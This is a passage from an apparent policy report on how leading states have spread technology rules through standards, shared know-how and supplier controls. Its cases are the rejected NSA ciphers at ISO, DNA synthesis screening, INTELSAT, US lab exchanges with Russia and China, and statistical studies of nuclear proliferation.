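Other experts asked how the designers had chosen the number of rounds. A cipher of this kind repeats a simple scrambling step many times, and each repetition is called a round. If the best known attack defeats 70 rounds out of 100, the remaining 30 are the safety margin. After resisting for a long time, the designers published an explanation in 2017 that put the margin above 25 percent for every version. When other experts calculated the margins from the designers' own numbers, about half the versions were below 25 percent.

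The committee's national bodies voted three times.

| Ballot closed | In favour | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% |
| Autumn 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| Early 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% |

The ciphers fell one vote short of two-thirds in the first ballot and passed that mark in the second, but several experts still had serious objections. At a meeting in Berlin, they asked whether the NSA knew of any attacks that academics had not published, and the editors refused to answer. The NSA did state that it knew of no technique for exploiting the ciphers, but this left part of the question open. Cryptographers also study attacks on shortened versions of a cipher, which do not break the full version but help to show how large its security margin is.

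In April 2018 the working group met in Wuhan, China. Of the 16 countries represented, eight voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue and four abstained. The group had too little information to be confident in the ciphers, and the designers had refused to give more. It said its decision was not a judgment on the ciphers' quality.

The NSA's ciphers may well have been sound. In *Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO*, the prominent cryptographer Schneier (2018) doubted that they contained a back door. Neal Ziring of the NSA called them "good block ciphers with solid security" in a statement to Tech Monitor. According to SC Media's *ISO decides not to approve two NSA encryption algorithms citing trust issues*, much of the distrust came from the Snowden documents, and experts from friendly countries such as Germany, Japan and Israel took part in the dispute. This distrust is hard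 to separate from the missing information, since the experts might have demanded less information from an agency they trusted.

Ashur and Luykx, who attended the meetings as experts and were critical of the NSA, give the most detailed account of them. The vote counts do not depend on their opinion, however, and suggest a limit to Büthe and Mattli's theory. The United States started early, presented a unified position and had its own people as editors, but these advantages were not enough once other delegations suspected its motives.

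### How DNA companies began to screen orders

Laboratories can order DNA by sending a genetic sequence to a company that builds the molecule. Scientists use this DNA to develop vaccines, crops and medicines, but some sequences come from dangerous viruses, bacteria or toxins. In 2002 researchers in New York showed that they could make infectious poliovirus without starting from a natural sample. Companies therefore began to compare orders with sequences from dangerous organisms. If they find a match, they check the customer's identity and reason for ordering.

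Gene synthesis companies wrote the first common screening rules, partly because they hoped to influence any that governments might impose. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes a short "standards war" in 2009 between a group of German companies and two large manufacturers. The manufacturers wanted a faster, fully automatic check but withdrew the idea after criticism. On 19 November that year, five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and announced a shared protocol with human review of doubtful orders. Eight days later, the US health department published similar draft guidance, which became final in 2010.

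The consortium and the US government have influenced each other's rules ever since. The consortium wrote the 2017 version of its protocol to help companies follow the American guidance. The health department broadened its guidance in 2023 to cover laboratories, resellers and makers of benchtop machines that produce DNA, and the consortium updated its protocol again in 2024. Britain issued similar guidance that October.

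The consortium now has 36 members with about 80 percent of the world market, according to Berman. One member, GenScript, is headquartered in China and screens orders although Chinese law does not require it. American guidance has thus influenced the company without a treaty or an export control. However, the protocol applies only to the consortium's members, and they face no legal penalty for ignoring it.

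ISO added a standard, ISO 20688-2, in 2024. NIST led the American advisory group to the committee that wrote it, and Epstein and colleagues see the standard as a step towards establishing US policy in the international market. Much of it concerns product quality, such as purity, but one clause deals with security.

ISO uses "should" for a recommendation and "shall" for a requirement. Under that clause, producers *should* screen the sequences that customers order, and they *shall* obtain a written description of the intended use if a customer orders DNA from a regulated pathogen or toxin. The standard also recommends keeping records of such orders for at least eight years. To make screening compulsory, a government would have to turn the first "should" into a duty as well as refer to the clause.

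### The law on DNA screening in 2026

When Berman surveyed national laws in the spring of 2026, only the United States and Britain had issued government guidance on screening, and no country required all providers to screen. A 2024 American framework told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screened, starting in April 2025. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace it within about three months, but they missed the deadline by more than a year. Berman considered the 2024 framework still in force, while Epstein and colleagues described it as rescinded.

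On 5 November 2026, the United States issued a policy requiring federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers, who must verify their customers and screen orders. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, so the last parts should apply from about October 2027. NIST must implement it but is not guaranteed enough money to do so, according to a Chinese report, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, welcomed the change from voluntary to verified screening.

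The policy uses the government's power as a customer. Berman cites an estimate that federally funded organisations make up about three-quarters of American demand for synthetic DNA. A company that screens orders for most of its customers may find it simpler to screen every order. The MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt hopes companies will do so, but the policy does not require it.

U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees, and Congress would have to pass a law to cover everyone else, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a bill introduced in early 2026, would require every company that sells synthetic DNA or benchtop DNA synthesizers in the United States to screen for sequences that the Commerce Department lists.

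The EU may rely on access to its market instead. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require sellers to verify that customers have a legitimate need for listed sequences and to refuse suspicious orders. The act would apply to anyone selling in the EU, including companies based elsewhere. EU lawmakers were still considering it in mid-2026. A bill in New Zealand would make breaking the screening rules a crime.

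Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that American requirements could spread screening to other countries through commercial incentives, without much diplomacy. She recommends matching the requirements to ISO standards, which would let a company follow one procedure in several markets. It is plausible that large exporters would adopt screening for these reasons, but less likely that a small company would if it sells only at home, in a country with no screening law.

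In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects, set a goal of having more than 80 percent of providers screen both orders and customers by 2030. The consortium's 80 percent is a share of sales, while this goal is a share of companies, so meeting it requires persuading many more small ones.

### How standards compare with export controls

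Unlike an export control, a technical standard cannot keep a product from a particular buyer. Anyone may use the AES encryption standard, for example, including an army under American sanctions.

Governments can also impose export controls faster than they can get international standards adopted, at least when they act alone or in small groups. ISO's experts spent three and a half years on Simon and Speck without agreeing on a standard. Standards also depend on foreign experts' trust in a way that export controls do not. Experts who doubt what the NSA tells them can vote against an American standard, but an American company must still apply for an export licence whatever they believe.

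Standards are more useful than export controls once a technology has spread too widely for anyone to withhold it. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, but foreign researchers were already designing ciphers as good as its own, as Belgians showed by winning NIST's competition. A standard also becomes more attractive as more people use it, because products that follow it work together, whereas exporters who obey a control may lose sales.

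Standards can also affect what happens inside a country. An export licence matters only when goods or knowledge go abroad or to foreigners, whereas a DNA company that follows the ISO standard checks domestic customers too. The standard refers companies to existing government lists of dangerous organisms, including the Australia Group's export control list.

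## How have leading states spread safety practice by sharing know-how?

Leading states have also spread rules by offering training, equipment or a share in a joint project to recipients that agree to accept inspections or change how they run their facilities. This requires much closer contact than publishing a standard, so the leading state may give away more than it intended.

### Atoms for Peace and the IAEA

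After the Second World War the United States kept most of its nuclear knowledge secret, even from Britain, which had helped build the first bombs. It changed this policy in December 1953, when President Eisenhower proposed an international agency to put nuclear material to peaceful use. Under his Atoms for Peace program, the United States offered research reactors, fuel and training to countries that promised not to use them for weapons.

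The political scientists Jeffrey Colgan and Nicholas Miller argue in *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019) that rivalry between the superpowers explains both the generous sharing of nuclear technology and the safeguards that followed. Each superpower led a group of weaker states and wanted to keep their loyalty. The Soviet Union criticised American leadership in front of other countries, a tactic Colgan and Miller call competitive shaming, and the United States responded with Atoms for Peace. The Soviet Union then tried to outdo the Americans with its own sharing programme.

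A client state with its own nuclear industry might become harder to control. According to a summary from the Watson Institute (2019) at Brown University, the superpowers cooperated on the IAEA to limit the risk that sharing nuclear technology posed to their own dominance. The agency's statute lets it assist nuclear projects but requires safeguards on them.

The theory helps explain why safeguards came later than the technology. The IAEA opened in 1957, after Canada had already agreed to supply India with the CIRUS reactor. Colgan and Miller present their history as a test of whether the theory is plausible. Other motives also fit the same events, such as gaining influence over buyers, which Gheorghe emphasises.

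### INTELSAT and the American lead in satellites

The United States had a larger lead in communications satellites. In 1964 it joined European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia in founding INTELSAT, an international organisation that owned a global satellite system. COMSAT, a private American company that Congress had created in 1962, managed the system for INTELSAT. Members contributed capital and paid for the service they used. In return they received a share of the revenue, free access to INTELSAT's technical information and the right to own ground stations, which connect satellites to national telephone networks.

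The United States could have built the INTELSAT satellite system alone, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which recommends it as a model for an international AI project. American officials preferred a joint system because they wanted a quick victory in the space race and influence in developing countries. They also feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly that served only rich countries.

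American negotiators knew how strong their position was. The State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964) said American bargaining power "may well be at its peak" while the United States had a monopoly on rockets and satellite technology. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but concluded they lacked the technology. The Soviet Union was not a serious alternative either. Pelton (2025), who later saw early Soviet communications satellites in a Russian museum, compares them to clunky "washing machines" and considers them well behind the American ones that INTELSAT bought.

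The voting rules reflected the American lead but left the other members some influence. Votes depended on expected telephone traffic, which gave the United States 60.1 percent of them. Important decisions needed another 12.5 percent, so the United States had to win over at least one European country. If a dispute about the budget, contracts or launches lasted 60 days, the extra share fell to 8.5 percent. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that much, so with their support the United States could go ahead without Europe.

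INTELSAT's members shared ground-station technology widely. American and British engineers gave seminars so detailed that they specified which books a station should keep. By 1979 even the Soviet Union, Cuba and Romania were using INTELSAT ground stations. The equipment also had military uses. In 1972 the US defence secretary, Melvin Laird, objected to selling a ground station to China because it would improve the Chinese military's communications.

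The United States was much less willing to share satellites and rockets. Under the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)* (1967), officials could refuse to export them, or to launch another country's satellite, if the buyer planned to use the technology in a way that conflicted with the single global system. Officials did not have to accept the buyer's account of its plans. The policy exempted ground stations.

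A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead, so this policy probably helped limit the spread of missiles. But its stated purpose was to protect INTELSAT from competitors and encourage allies to use American military satellites instead of building their own. INTELSAT is therefore better evidence of how a technological lead shapes an agreement than of how to stop proliferation.

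### How Europe escaped the American terms

France and West Germany agreed in 1967 to build their own communications satellites, called Symphonie. They first described the project as experimental, which would have made it eligible for American help. Within months its sponsors, led by France, made it known that they wanted a working regional system, according to the CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970). In 1970 the two countries failed to get several important satellite parts from American manufacturers.

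Europe's rocket programme then failed, so France and West Germany had to launch their Symphonie satellites on American rockets in 1974 and 1975. The US State Department agreed on condition that they not use the satellites commercially. The project's managers considered this protectionism, according to Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications*. Airbus grew out of the companies that built Symphonie, so it is not a neutral source, but Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* also reports that the launch contract allowed only experimental and humanitarian use.

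The American position inside INTELSAT had already weakened. In 1964 the Europeans had accepted temporary terms in exchange for a promise to renegotiate, and the permanent agreement took effect in 1973.

| Issue | Temporary terms, 1964 | Permanent terms, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American share of votes | 60.1 percent at first, never below 50.5 percent | No more than 40 percent |
| Management | COMSAT | INTELSAT itself, after a transition lasting until 1979 |
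| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed through a set procedure |

The American lead had secured very favourable terms for nine years. INTELSAT reached every continent by 1969 and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. But Hubert Curien, who headed the French and European space agencies, said the Symphonie episode helped persuade Europe to develop its own rocket, Ariane. INTELSAT launched a satellite on an Ariane rocket in 1983.

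### Russian and American weapons laboratories

Safety help is harder to arrange between rivals, because each must protect secrets from the other. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia had to store and dismantle a huge number of nuclear weapons, some past their certified lifetimes. In February 1992, the heads of the American and Russian weapons laboratories visited each other's sites, including two formerly secret Russian cities, according to *Nuclear cooperation essential*, from the Stanford research institute FSI.

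That December a Russian laboratory official, Rady Ilkaev, proposed direct, unclassified talks on weapon safety, as CISAC's *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe* recounts. The two governments signed a warhead safety and security agreement in 1994, and exchanges under it continued until 2005. The wider cooperation between the laboratories involved several thousand scientists and engineers, according to CISAC's *Cooperation of U.S., Russian Scientists Helped Avoid Nuclear Catastrophe*.

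In one project, American scientists helped their Russian counterparts develop an automated system that tracked the location and condition of warheads. In another, they worked on how to show that a container held weapons-grade plutonium without revealing anything else about the plutonium. Radiation measurements can confirm that it is weapons-grade, but they also reveal its age, mass and composition, and Russian law protected some of that information.

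Their solution was an "information barrier", a shielded device that takes the full measurement but displays only "yes" or "no". An inspector might ask whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, as it would be in weapons-grade material. The device displays the answer, then erases the data. A separate circuit shuts the device down if someone tampers with it.

The scientists demonstrated an information barrier at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, in 2000. Participants considered it workable, but the two governments never used it to verify an agreement. The demonstration therefore shows that inspectors can check a claim without seeing the secret information behind it, but not that governments would trust such a device to verify a treaty.

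### Why the Chinese exchange ended

American cooperation with China was much smaller. It began in July 1994, when Robert Einhorn of the State Department asked the Department of Energy to set up scientific exchanges, according to *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998). Prindle managed the China programme at Sandia, another American weapons laboratory. The funding covered about two full-time staff.

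Most of the work was on protecting and accounting for nuclear material. In 1997 and 1998, American specialists taught workshops in Beijing on designing security for storage sites and deciding where to place cameras, alarms and measuring equipment. The two sides also wrote a shared glossary and built a model storage facility. The Americans supplied metal detectors, encrypted locks and a barcode system, while the Chinese supplied the building, fences and instruments to measure nuclear material.

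Both governments took precautions against spying. They approved every topic in advance. The United States also checked visitors' backgrounds, limited which parts of its laboratories they could enter and briefed its own staff on how to handle sensitive questions. The institute that is thought to run China's nuclear test site declined a joint experiment on detecting underground explosions, apparently because the data might have revealed how powerful past Chinese tests were.

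In 1999 a committee of the US House of Representatives, led by Christopher Cox, alleged that China had stolen American nuclear secrets and that US-China arms control exchanges had helped it do so. The United States suspended the exchange programme. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* disputes that the exchanges were uncontrolled and says elaborate precautions were in place from the beginning. Hecker (2026), a former director of Los Alamos, also rejects the common view that China's weapons programme succeeded mainly through "grand theft" of American knowledge.

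Both accounts favour the laboratories, but the best-known criminal case against a laboratory scientist also largely failed. Prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee of Los Alamos with 59 offences and held him for nine months. They then dropped every charge except one of unlawfully keeping defence information. China may still have spied on the laboratories, but nobody has publicly shown that it obtained weapon designs through the exchange. This suggests that the exchange ended mainly because of a political scandal.

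The United States and China later worked together on civilian nuclear security and opened a training centre in Beijing in 2016. The exchange between their weapons laboratories was more sensitive. In 2014, the physicist Hui Zhang was still calling for it to resume, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014).

### When can a state share a safety technique without its weapon design?

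Sharing safety know-how with a rival may also reveal how a state's weapons work. Political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines this problem in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). One of his main examples is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. Every nuclear power benefits if its rivals' weapons have such locks. But advanced versions are built deep into the warhead, so explaining how they work may reveal how the warhead works.

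Ding argues that how a state can share a technique depends on the technique's complexity. If the idea is simple, the state can describe it in general terms and let the recipient work out the details. In the 1960s the United States told the Soviet Union the basic idea of the lock. The strategist Thomas Schelling said of early versions that, after learning the concept, "a 12-year-old could comprehend the mechanics within minutes."

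Complex techniques also require tacit knowledge, practical skill that is gained through experience and hard to write down, so the helper has to work closely with the recipient. This increases the risk of disclosing secrets. Scientists who already know each other can reduce this risk. By the late 1990s, American scientists knew their Russian colleagues well enough to tell them, without describing the American design, that an approach would not work.

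Chinese scientists asked for help with older locks in the early 1990s, but the United States refused. American and Chinese specialists had little experience working together, and Chinese scientists reportedly confused the locks with another safety technique. This supports Ding's argument, but politics could also explain the refusal. Relations were poor after the Chinese government violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989, and American officials had reason to fear being accused of helping China's military. If the older locks were as simple as Schelling suggested, technical risk alone cannot explain the refusal.

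### Nuclear safety rules after Chernobyl

Civilian reactors involve fewer military secrets, so states have shared safety knowledge about them more openly. The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, spread radioactive material across much of Europe in April 1986. Soviet authorities announced the accident only after Swedish instruments detected the fallout. That September, governments adopted one treaty that requires early warning of such accidents and another that organises emergency help.

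The IAEA publishes safety standards at three levels: general principles, requirements and practical guidance. The standards bind the IAEA's own work and the projects it assists, but states otherwise decide for themselves whether to write them into law.

The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety turned some of these principles into legal duties. Each party must separate its nuclear regulator from bodies that promote nuclear power. It must also review its existing plants, make reasonable improvements and plan to close any it cannot make safe. Every three years the parties submit reports and question one another about them. The convention has no inspectors or penalties, so compliance depends mainly on governments wanting to avoid embarrassment in front of other countries' experts.

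Plant operators have a separate system of review. In 1989 companies from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in Moscow. They took its main method from an institute that American companies had set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Experienced staff from other plants visit a site, watch people work and compare what they see with best practice elsewhere. The association keeps its findings confidential, which encourages operators to be frank but prevents outsiders from judging how well the reviews work.

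Western governments had more influence when they could offer something in return. Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria agreed to close old Soviet-designed reactors as part of joining the European Union, and the EU helped pay for the closures. At the end of 2009, Lithuania shut down its last one, which was the same basic type as Chernobyl's.

Leading states have also kept safety rules weaker than others wanted. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to set stricter goals for new reactors and require improvements to old ones. The United States and Russia opposed the amendment, and in 2015 the parties adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

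### Does help build the capability it is meant to contain?

The main objection to sharing know-how is that it may strengthen the programme it is supposed to restrain. India's use of the CIRUS reactor is the obvious example. According to the CIA, INTELSAT similarly helped foreign companies compete with American ones. Companies outside the United States won no contracts for the first generation of satellites but at least 28 percent for the fourth. Sharing weapon safety technology may also make a government more willing to deploy more weapons or keep them closer to readiness, because it trusts the locks on them.

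Miller (2017) argues that civilian nuclear help seldom leads to nuclear weapons, although statistical studies of nuclear assistance contradict this. The risk also depends on what a state shares. A reprocessing plant produces material usable in weapons, while a barcode system for nuclear material mostly makes theft easier to notice. So although the CIRUS case is a strong argument against supplying reactors without safeguards, it gives little reason to avoid teaching a rival to guard its nuclear material.

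That distinction is less useful for techniques built into a warhead, where safety and design are hard to separate. Zhang proposed reviving the Chinese exchange by starting with "less sensitive activities". This would give scientists time to build the relationships that Ding considers necessary for more complex work, although the Cox affair showed how quickly politicians can end such relationships.

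## Did supplier controls slow the spread of nuclear weapons?

Supplier controls probably delayed several nuclear weapons programmes and exposed others. The evidence that the controls prevented many countries from getting the bomb is much weaker. Because there are only ten nuclear states to examine, a study's result can depend on how it classifies two or three of them.

### Could countries manage without imports?

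Most countries seeking a bomb today would try to make the material for it with gas centrifuges. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) examined how centrifuges were developed in twenty countries, using national histories and once-secret American and British government studies. Kemp's team also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. According to MIT News' *3 Questions*, more than a dozen countries developed centrifuges independently.

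Kemp concludes that nearly every state could now build a basic centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign help or any material that export controls could cover. The technical barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, and today's policies would not have stopped the earlier programmes. Centrifuge plants are also very hard to detect. Kemp therefore wants governments to address the reasons countries seek nuclear weapons, such as military threats and the desire for status.

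The history supports Kemp's emphasis on motives. Most of the countries that mastered centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb, and export controls cannot explain their restraint because these countries already had the technology. However, a study of centrifuge programmes leaves out any government that never started one because it looked too expensive or slow. Kemp makes an exception for Libya and possibly Iraq, whose governments could not manage a research programme well. Technical barriers can make such weaknesses worse, so controls may still work against badly run states.

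### Delay, cost and detection

Supplier controls can be useful even if they don't stop a weapons programme. *Beyond Nonproliferation* (Ellis, 2001) studied exports by Russia, China and North Korea and found that the usual non-proliferation tools had little effect on them. But in some cases those tools could slow a weapons programme, make it more expensive or damage its reputation. During a delay, a country's leadership or its relations with its neighbours may change.

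Iraq shows how much can depend on timing. After Israel bombed its main reactor in 1981, Iraq secretly turned to uranium enrichment. A 1983 CIA report found no identifiable weapons programme and assumed that Iraq would need a foreign reactor to build a bomb. According to Miller, Iraq was probably only a few years from a basic nuclear weapon when the Gulf War led to the end of its programme. Any earlier delay proved valuable partly by luck, because the war had other causes.

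Controls also give officials a chance to notice suspicious orders. In 1998 Iraq bought several machines that break up kidney stones, which UN sanctions allowed as medical equipment. It also ordered 120 spare electronic switches of a type that can detonate a nuclear weapon. Germany approved the machines, but Iraq never received the spare switches, according to Fuhrmann's *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*.

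Montgomery (2025) argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that even successful smuggling can slow a programme, using the case of Abdul Qadeer Khan. The centrifuge plans that Khan took from Urenco were incomplete and inaccurate, and Urenco had already abandoned the design. Pakistan followed these plans instead of pursuing the simpler machine it had intended to build. Kemp estimates that Pakistan took six years to complete its design, while countries that developed simple centrifuges themselves took an average of two years.

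Khan later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. He said the Iranians and Libyans "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how". His customers used the same parts, which helped American and British intelligence agencies recognise their orders. By 2000 the agencies knew that Khan was shipping equipment to Libya, and in 2003 they tracked parts from the factory to a ship that was then intercepted. Knowledge of the design also helped saboteurs attack Iran's centrifuges, including with the Stuxnet computer virus.

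Montgomery calls the spread of these centrifuges a non-proliferation success on balance. That seems too generous. Montgomery assumes that Khan's customers could otherwise have built simpler machines quickly, which is doubtful for Libya. North Korea chose a better design and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. Its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's help did not speed it up. But that help probably allowed North Korea to build a larger arsenal.

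Kemp and Montgomery disagree less than they seem to. Intelligence agencies can trace the parts a country buys abroad, but they may have nothing to trace if it makes everything itself. Controls are therefore most useful against governments that lack the skills to do without imports or don't have confidence in their own engineers.

### Fuhrmann and Kroenig on nuclear assistance

If foreign help makes weapons more likely, restricting that help should make them less likely. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, tested whether civilian nuclear help makes weapons more likely, using more than 2,000 bilateral cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civilian help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed, especially if they faced a security threat. This was true even of help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying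 a research reactor. Fuhrmann argues that such help gives a country expertise and creates a nuclear bureaucracy, which makes a weapons programme easier and more tempting.

However, signed agreements are only a rough measure of the help countries received. Miller points out that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Fuhrmann also found that countries already pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive civilian technology. Some countries may have signed agreements because they already wanted a bomb.

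Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, studied a much narrower category, which he calls sensitive nuclear assistance. It includes help with designing or building a weapon, supplies of large amounts of bomb material, and help with enrichment or reprocessing plants, but not ordinary reactors or scientific exchanges. He identified twelve countries that received this assistance by 2000 and estimated how it changed their chance of acquiring a bomb in any given year.

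Kroenig estimated that the risk of acquiring nuclear weapons was about eight times as high for a country that had received sensitive nuclear assistance as for a similar country that had not. When he compared recipients only with the countries most like them in wealth, rivalries, alliances and other respects, the risk was more than thirteen times as high. The first estimate is very imprecise, with a published standard error that implies a range from about two to about 28 times.

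Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period Kroenig studied, and only three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received sensitive assistance. Kroenig's result holds if any one of the three is left out, but not if any two are. It also depends on what counts as assistance. In a review of Kroenig's later book, the historian Alex Wellerstein notes that his definition excludes Britain's part in the American wartime bomb project, although the United States essentially accepted that this would lead to a British bomb.

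The individual cases make Kroenig's argument more convincing than the statistics alone. In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France then built it a larger reactor and a reprocessing plant, trained its scientists and gave it a weapon design, and by 1967 Israel had assembled a bomb. When China supplied Pakistan with enrichment technology in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was working. Khan's customers mostly went without such help, which may be why smuggled designs were much less useful to them.

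### Miller on nuclear power

In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller asks whether building power reactors makes a country more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Twenty-eight countries built or inherited such reactors by 2009 without pursuing a bomb. Of the seventeen countries that pursued one after 1954, only five had begun a nuclear energy programme first. Only Argentina already had a working power reactor, and scholars dispute whether it wanted a bomb.

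Miller then compared the chance that a country would start a weapons programme in a given year between 1954 and 2000. The table also shows the number of programmes behind each percentage, which can be worked out from the number of observations.

| Status of power reactors | Annual chance of starting a weapons programme | Number of programmes started |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor operating | 0.17% | 1 |
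| No reactor operating | 0.25% | 14 |
| Reactor operating or under construction | 0.51% | 4 |
| No reactor operating or under construction | 0.20% | 11 |

In the last two rows, the risk is more than twice as high for countries with nuclear energy, but these countries are also usually richer and more industrialised, which makes a weapons programme easier. Miller ran nine versions of the analysis, most of which adjusted for such differences. None showed a clear effect, and in seven the estimated risk was lower for countries with energy programmes. With so few cases, the analysis could easily miss a moderate effect. One of the adjusted estimates put the odds 40 percent higher for countries with energy programmes, though Miller could not distinguish this from chance.

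Nuclear energy did not clearly help countries finish a bomb either. Four of the nine countries that pursued weapons alongside an energy programme succeeded (44 percent), compared with three of the eight that did so without one (38 percent). The size of this gap depends on how North Korea, a difficult case, is classified. Moving it from the second group to the first changes the success rates to 50 percent and about 29 percent.

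Miller argues that reactors attract attention and make a country dependent on foreign suppliers. In sixty declassified American intelligence assessments, analysts underestimated 15 percent of weapons programmes in countries with nuclear energy and 52 percent in countries without it. They overestimated 48 percent and 15 percent respectively. Reactors therefore seem to have made analysts more alarmed but not much more accurate. Countries pursuing weapons were also more than three times as likely to face American sanctions in a given year if they had a nuclear energy programme.

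### Why the studies reach different answers

Fuhrmann, Kroenig and Miller used overlapping information about the same countries but counted different kinds of help.

| Study | Help measured | Main outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | Civilian cooperation agreements of all kinds | Starting a weapons programme and acquiring a bomb | More likely |
| Kroenig | Weapon designs, bomb material, enrichment and reprocessing | Acquiring a bomb | Much more likely |
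| Miller | Power reactors, operating or under construction | Starting a weapons programme and acquiring a bomb | No clear change |

Kroenig's and Miller's findings are compatible because a reprocessing plant brings a country much closer to a bomb than a power station does, and gives the supplier less influence afterwards. Kroenig also separately tested help with building research and power reactors, and found that countries that received it were, if anything, less likely to acquire nuclear weapons. He suggests that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain may be the reason.

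Fuhrmann's result is harder to reconcile with Miller's, because Fuhrmann found a higher risk even from agreements related to nuclear power. Miller answers that a full energy programme differs from an agreement on paper. A country may lose little by tearing up an agreement, but losing fuel for its power stations could damage its economy.

Miller left treaty membership out of the main analysis because a country might join the treaty to get reactors, in which case adjusting for membership could hide some of the effect of having them. Adding membership to the analysis later did not change the results much.

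Miller thinks fears about nuclear power may have been "a self-defeating prophecy". Governments worried that reactors would lead to bombs, so they introduced inspections and conditions of sale that made this less likely. If so, the lack of a clear link between reactors and bombs is evidence that controls worked. But there would also be no clear link if power reactors had never been very dangerous, and the data cannot rule that out.

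### The threat of sanctions

In an earlier article, *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller argued that the threat of American sanctions works mainly before a country starts a weapons programme. Since the late 1970s, US law has required sanctions against some countries that seek nuclear weapons. Governments that depend heavily on the United States have the most to lose, so they are the least likely to start. Those that go ahead tend to have little to lose, and sanctions usually fail to stop them.

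Studying only the sanctions that were imposed can make an effective threat look useless. Suppose twenty governments consider building a bomb. Fifteen depend on American trade and drop the idea rather than risk sanctions. The other five go ahead and face sanctions, and one of them gives up. A study of imposed sanctions would find a success rate of one in five, although sixteen of the twenty governments had stopped.

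It is plausible that supplier controls slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but this is hard to test because a government that drops the idea of building them may leave no record of why. Some of the best evidence comes from governments that had already started weapons programmes. Most Taiwanese officials at a 1977 meeting favoured accepting American demands because nuclear plants would soon supply half of Taiwan's electricity and the United States controlled the plants' fuel. Canada threatened to withhold power reactors from South Korea unless it gave up a planned reprocessing plant. Taiwan and South Korea both ended their weapons programmes in the late 1970s.

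Sweden had planned to make plutonium for weapons in its civilian reactors. But those reactors used American heavy water, and military use would have violated the spirit of its agreement with the United States. By 1963 Swedish officials had decided that a different type of reactor made more financial sense, although it needed American fuel and came with American inspections. The United States had kept the price of enriched uranium low to encourage countries to choose such reactors.

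All three were friendly to the United States, and Miller acknowledges that this makes them easy cases for the theory. The United States also threatened to withdraw military protection from Taiwan and South Korea, so the fuel supply was only one source of pressure.

The threat of sanctions was weaker elsewhere. France built its bomb before the United States had a firm non-proliferation policy. South African leaders expected apartheid to keep sanctions in place whatever they did about their weapons programme. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s but waived them when other interests seemed more important. Petrovics (2021) adds in *The Right Tool* that judging such policies only as successes or failures overlooks cases where pressure makes the problem worse.

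### Why cause is hard to establish

If suppliers refuse the countries they most suspect of seeking nuclear weapons, the remaining buyers will be unusually safe, and nuclear trade will look less dangerous than it is. Miller found little sign that this happened often with power reactors. The United States and others tried to keep such reactors from Libya and Iran, for example, but succeeded only with Libya.

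The bias can also make sensitive nuclear assistance look more important than it was. In *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) found that strategic interests explained such assistance better than commercial ones did. The Soviet Union, for example, helped China partly because it feared an American attack on the Chinese mainland. A supplier with such motives may choose a country that badly needs a bomb and would have tried to build one anyway. Researchers can adjust for a country's wealth, rivalries and alliances, but they have no good measure of how much its leaders want nuclear weapons.

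The small number of cases makes these problems worse. Miller notes that statistical studies have identified more than thirty supposedly significant predictors of nuclear proliferation. That is more than the number of countries that have built a bomb, so some of the predictors are probably coincidences.

Exporters also tightened their rules in the same decades that many countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty or gained the protection of a nuclear ally. The end of the Cold War then removed some countries' reasons for wanting a bomb just as the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted full-scope safeguards. Gheorghe's count of new nuclear states cannot separate these causes. The years when the suppliers' group did not meet cannot separate them either, because the United States was tightening its own export and sanctions laws at that time.

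### Why new technologies have had small effects

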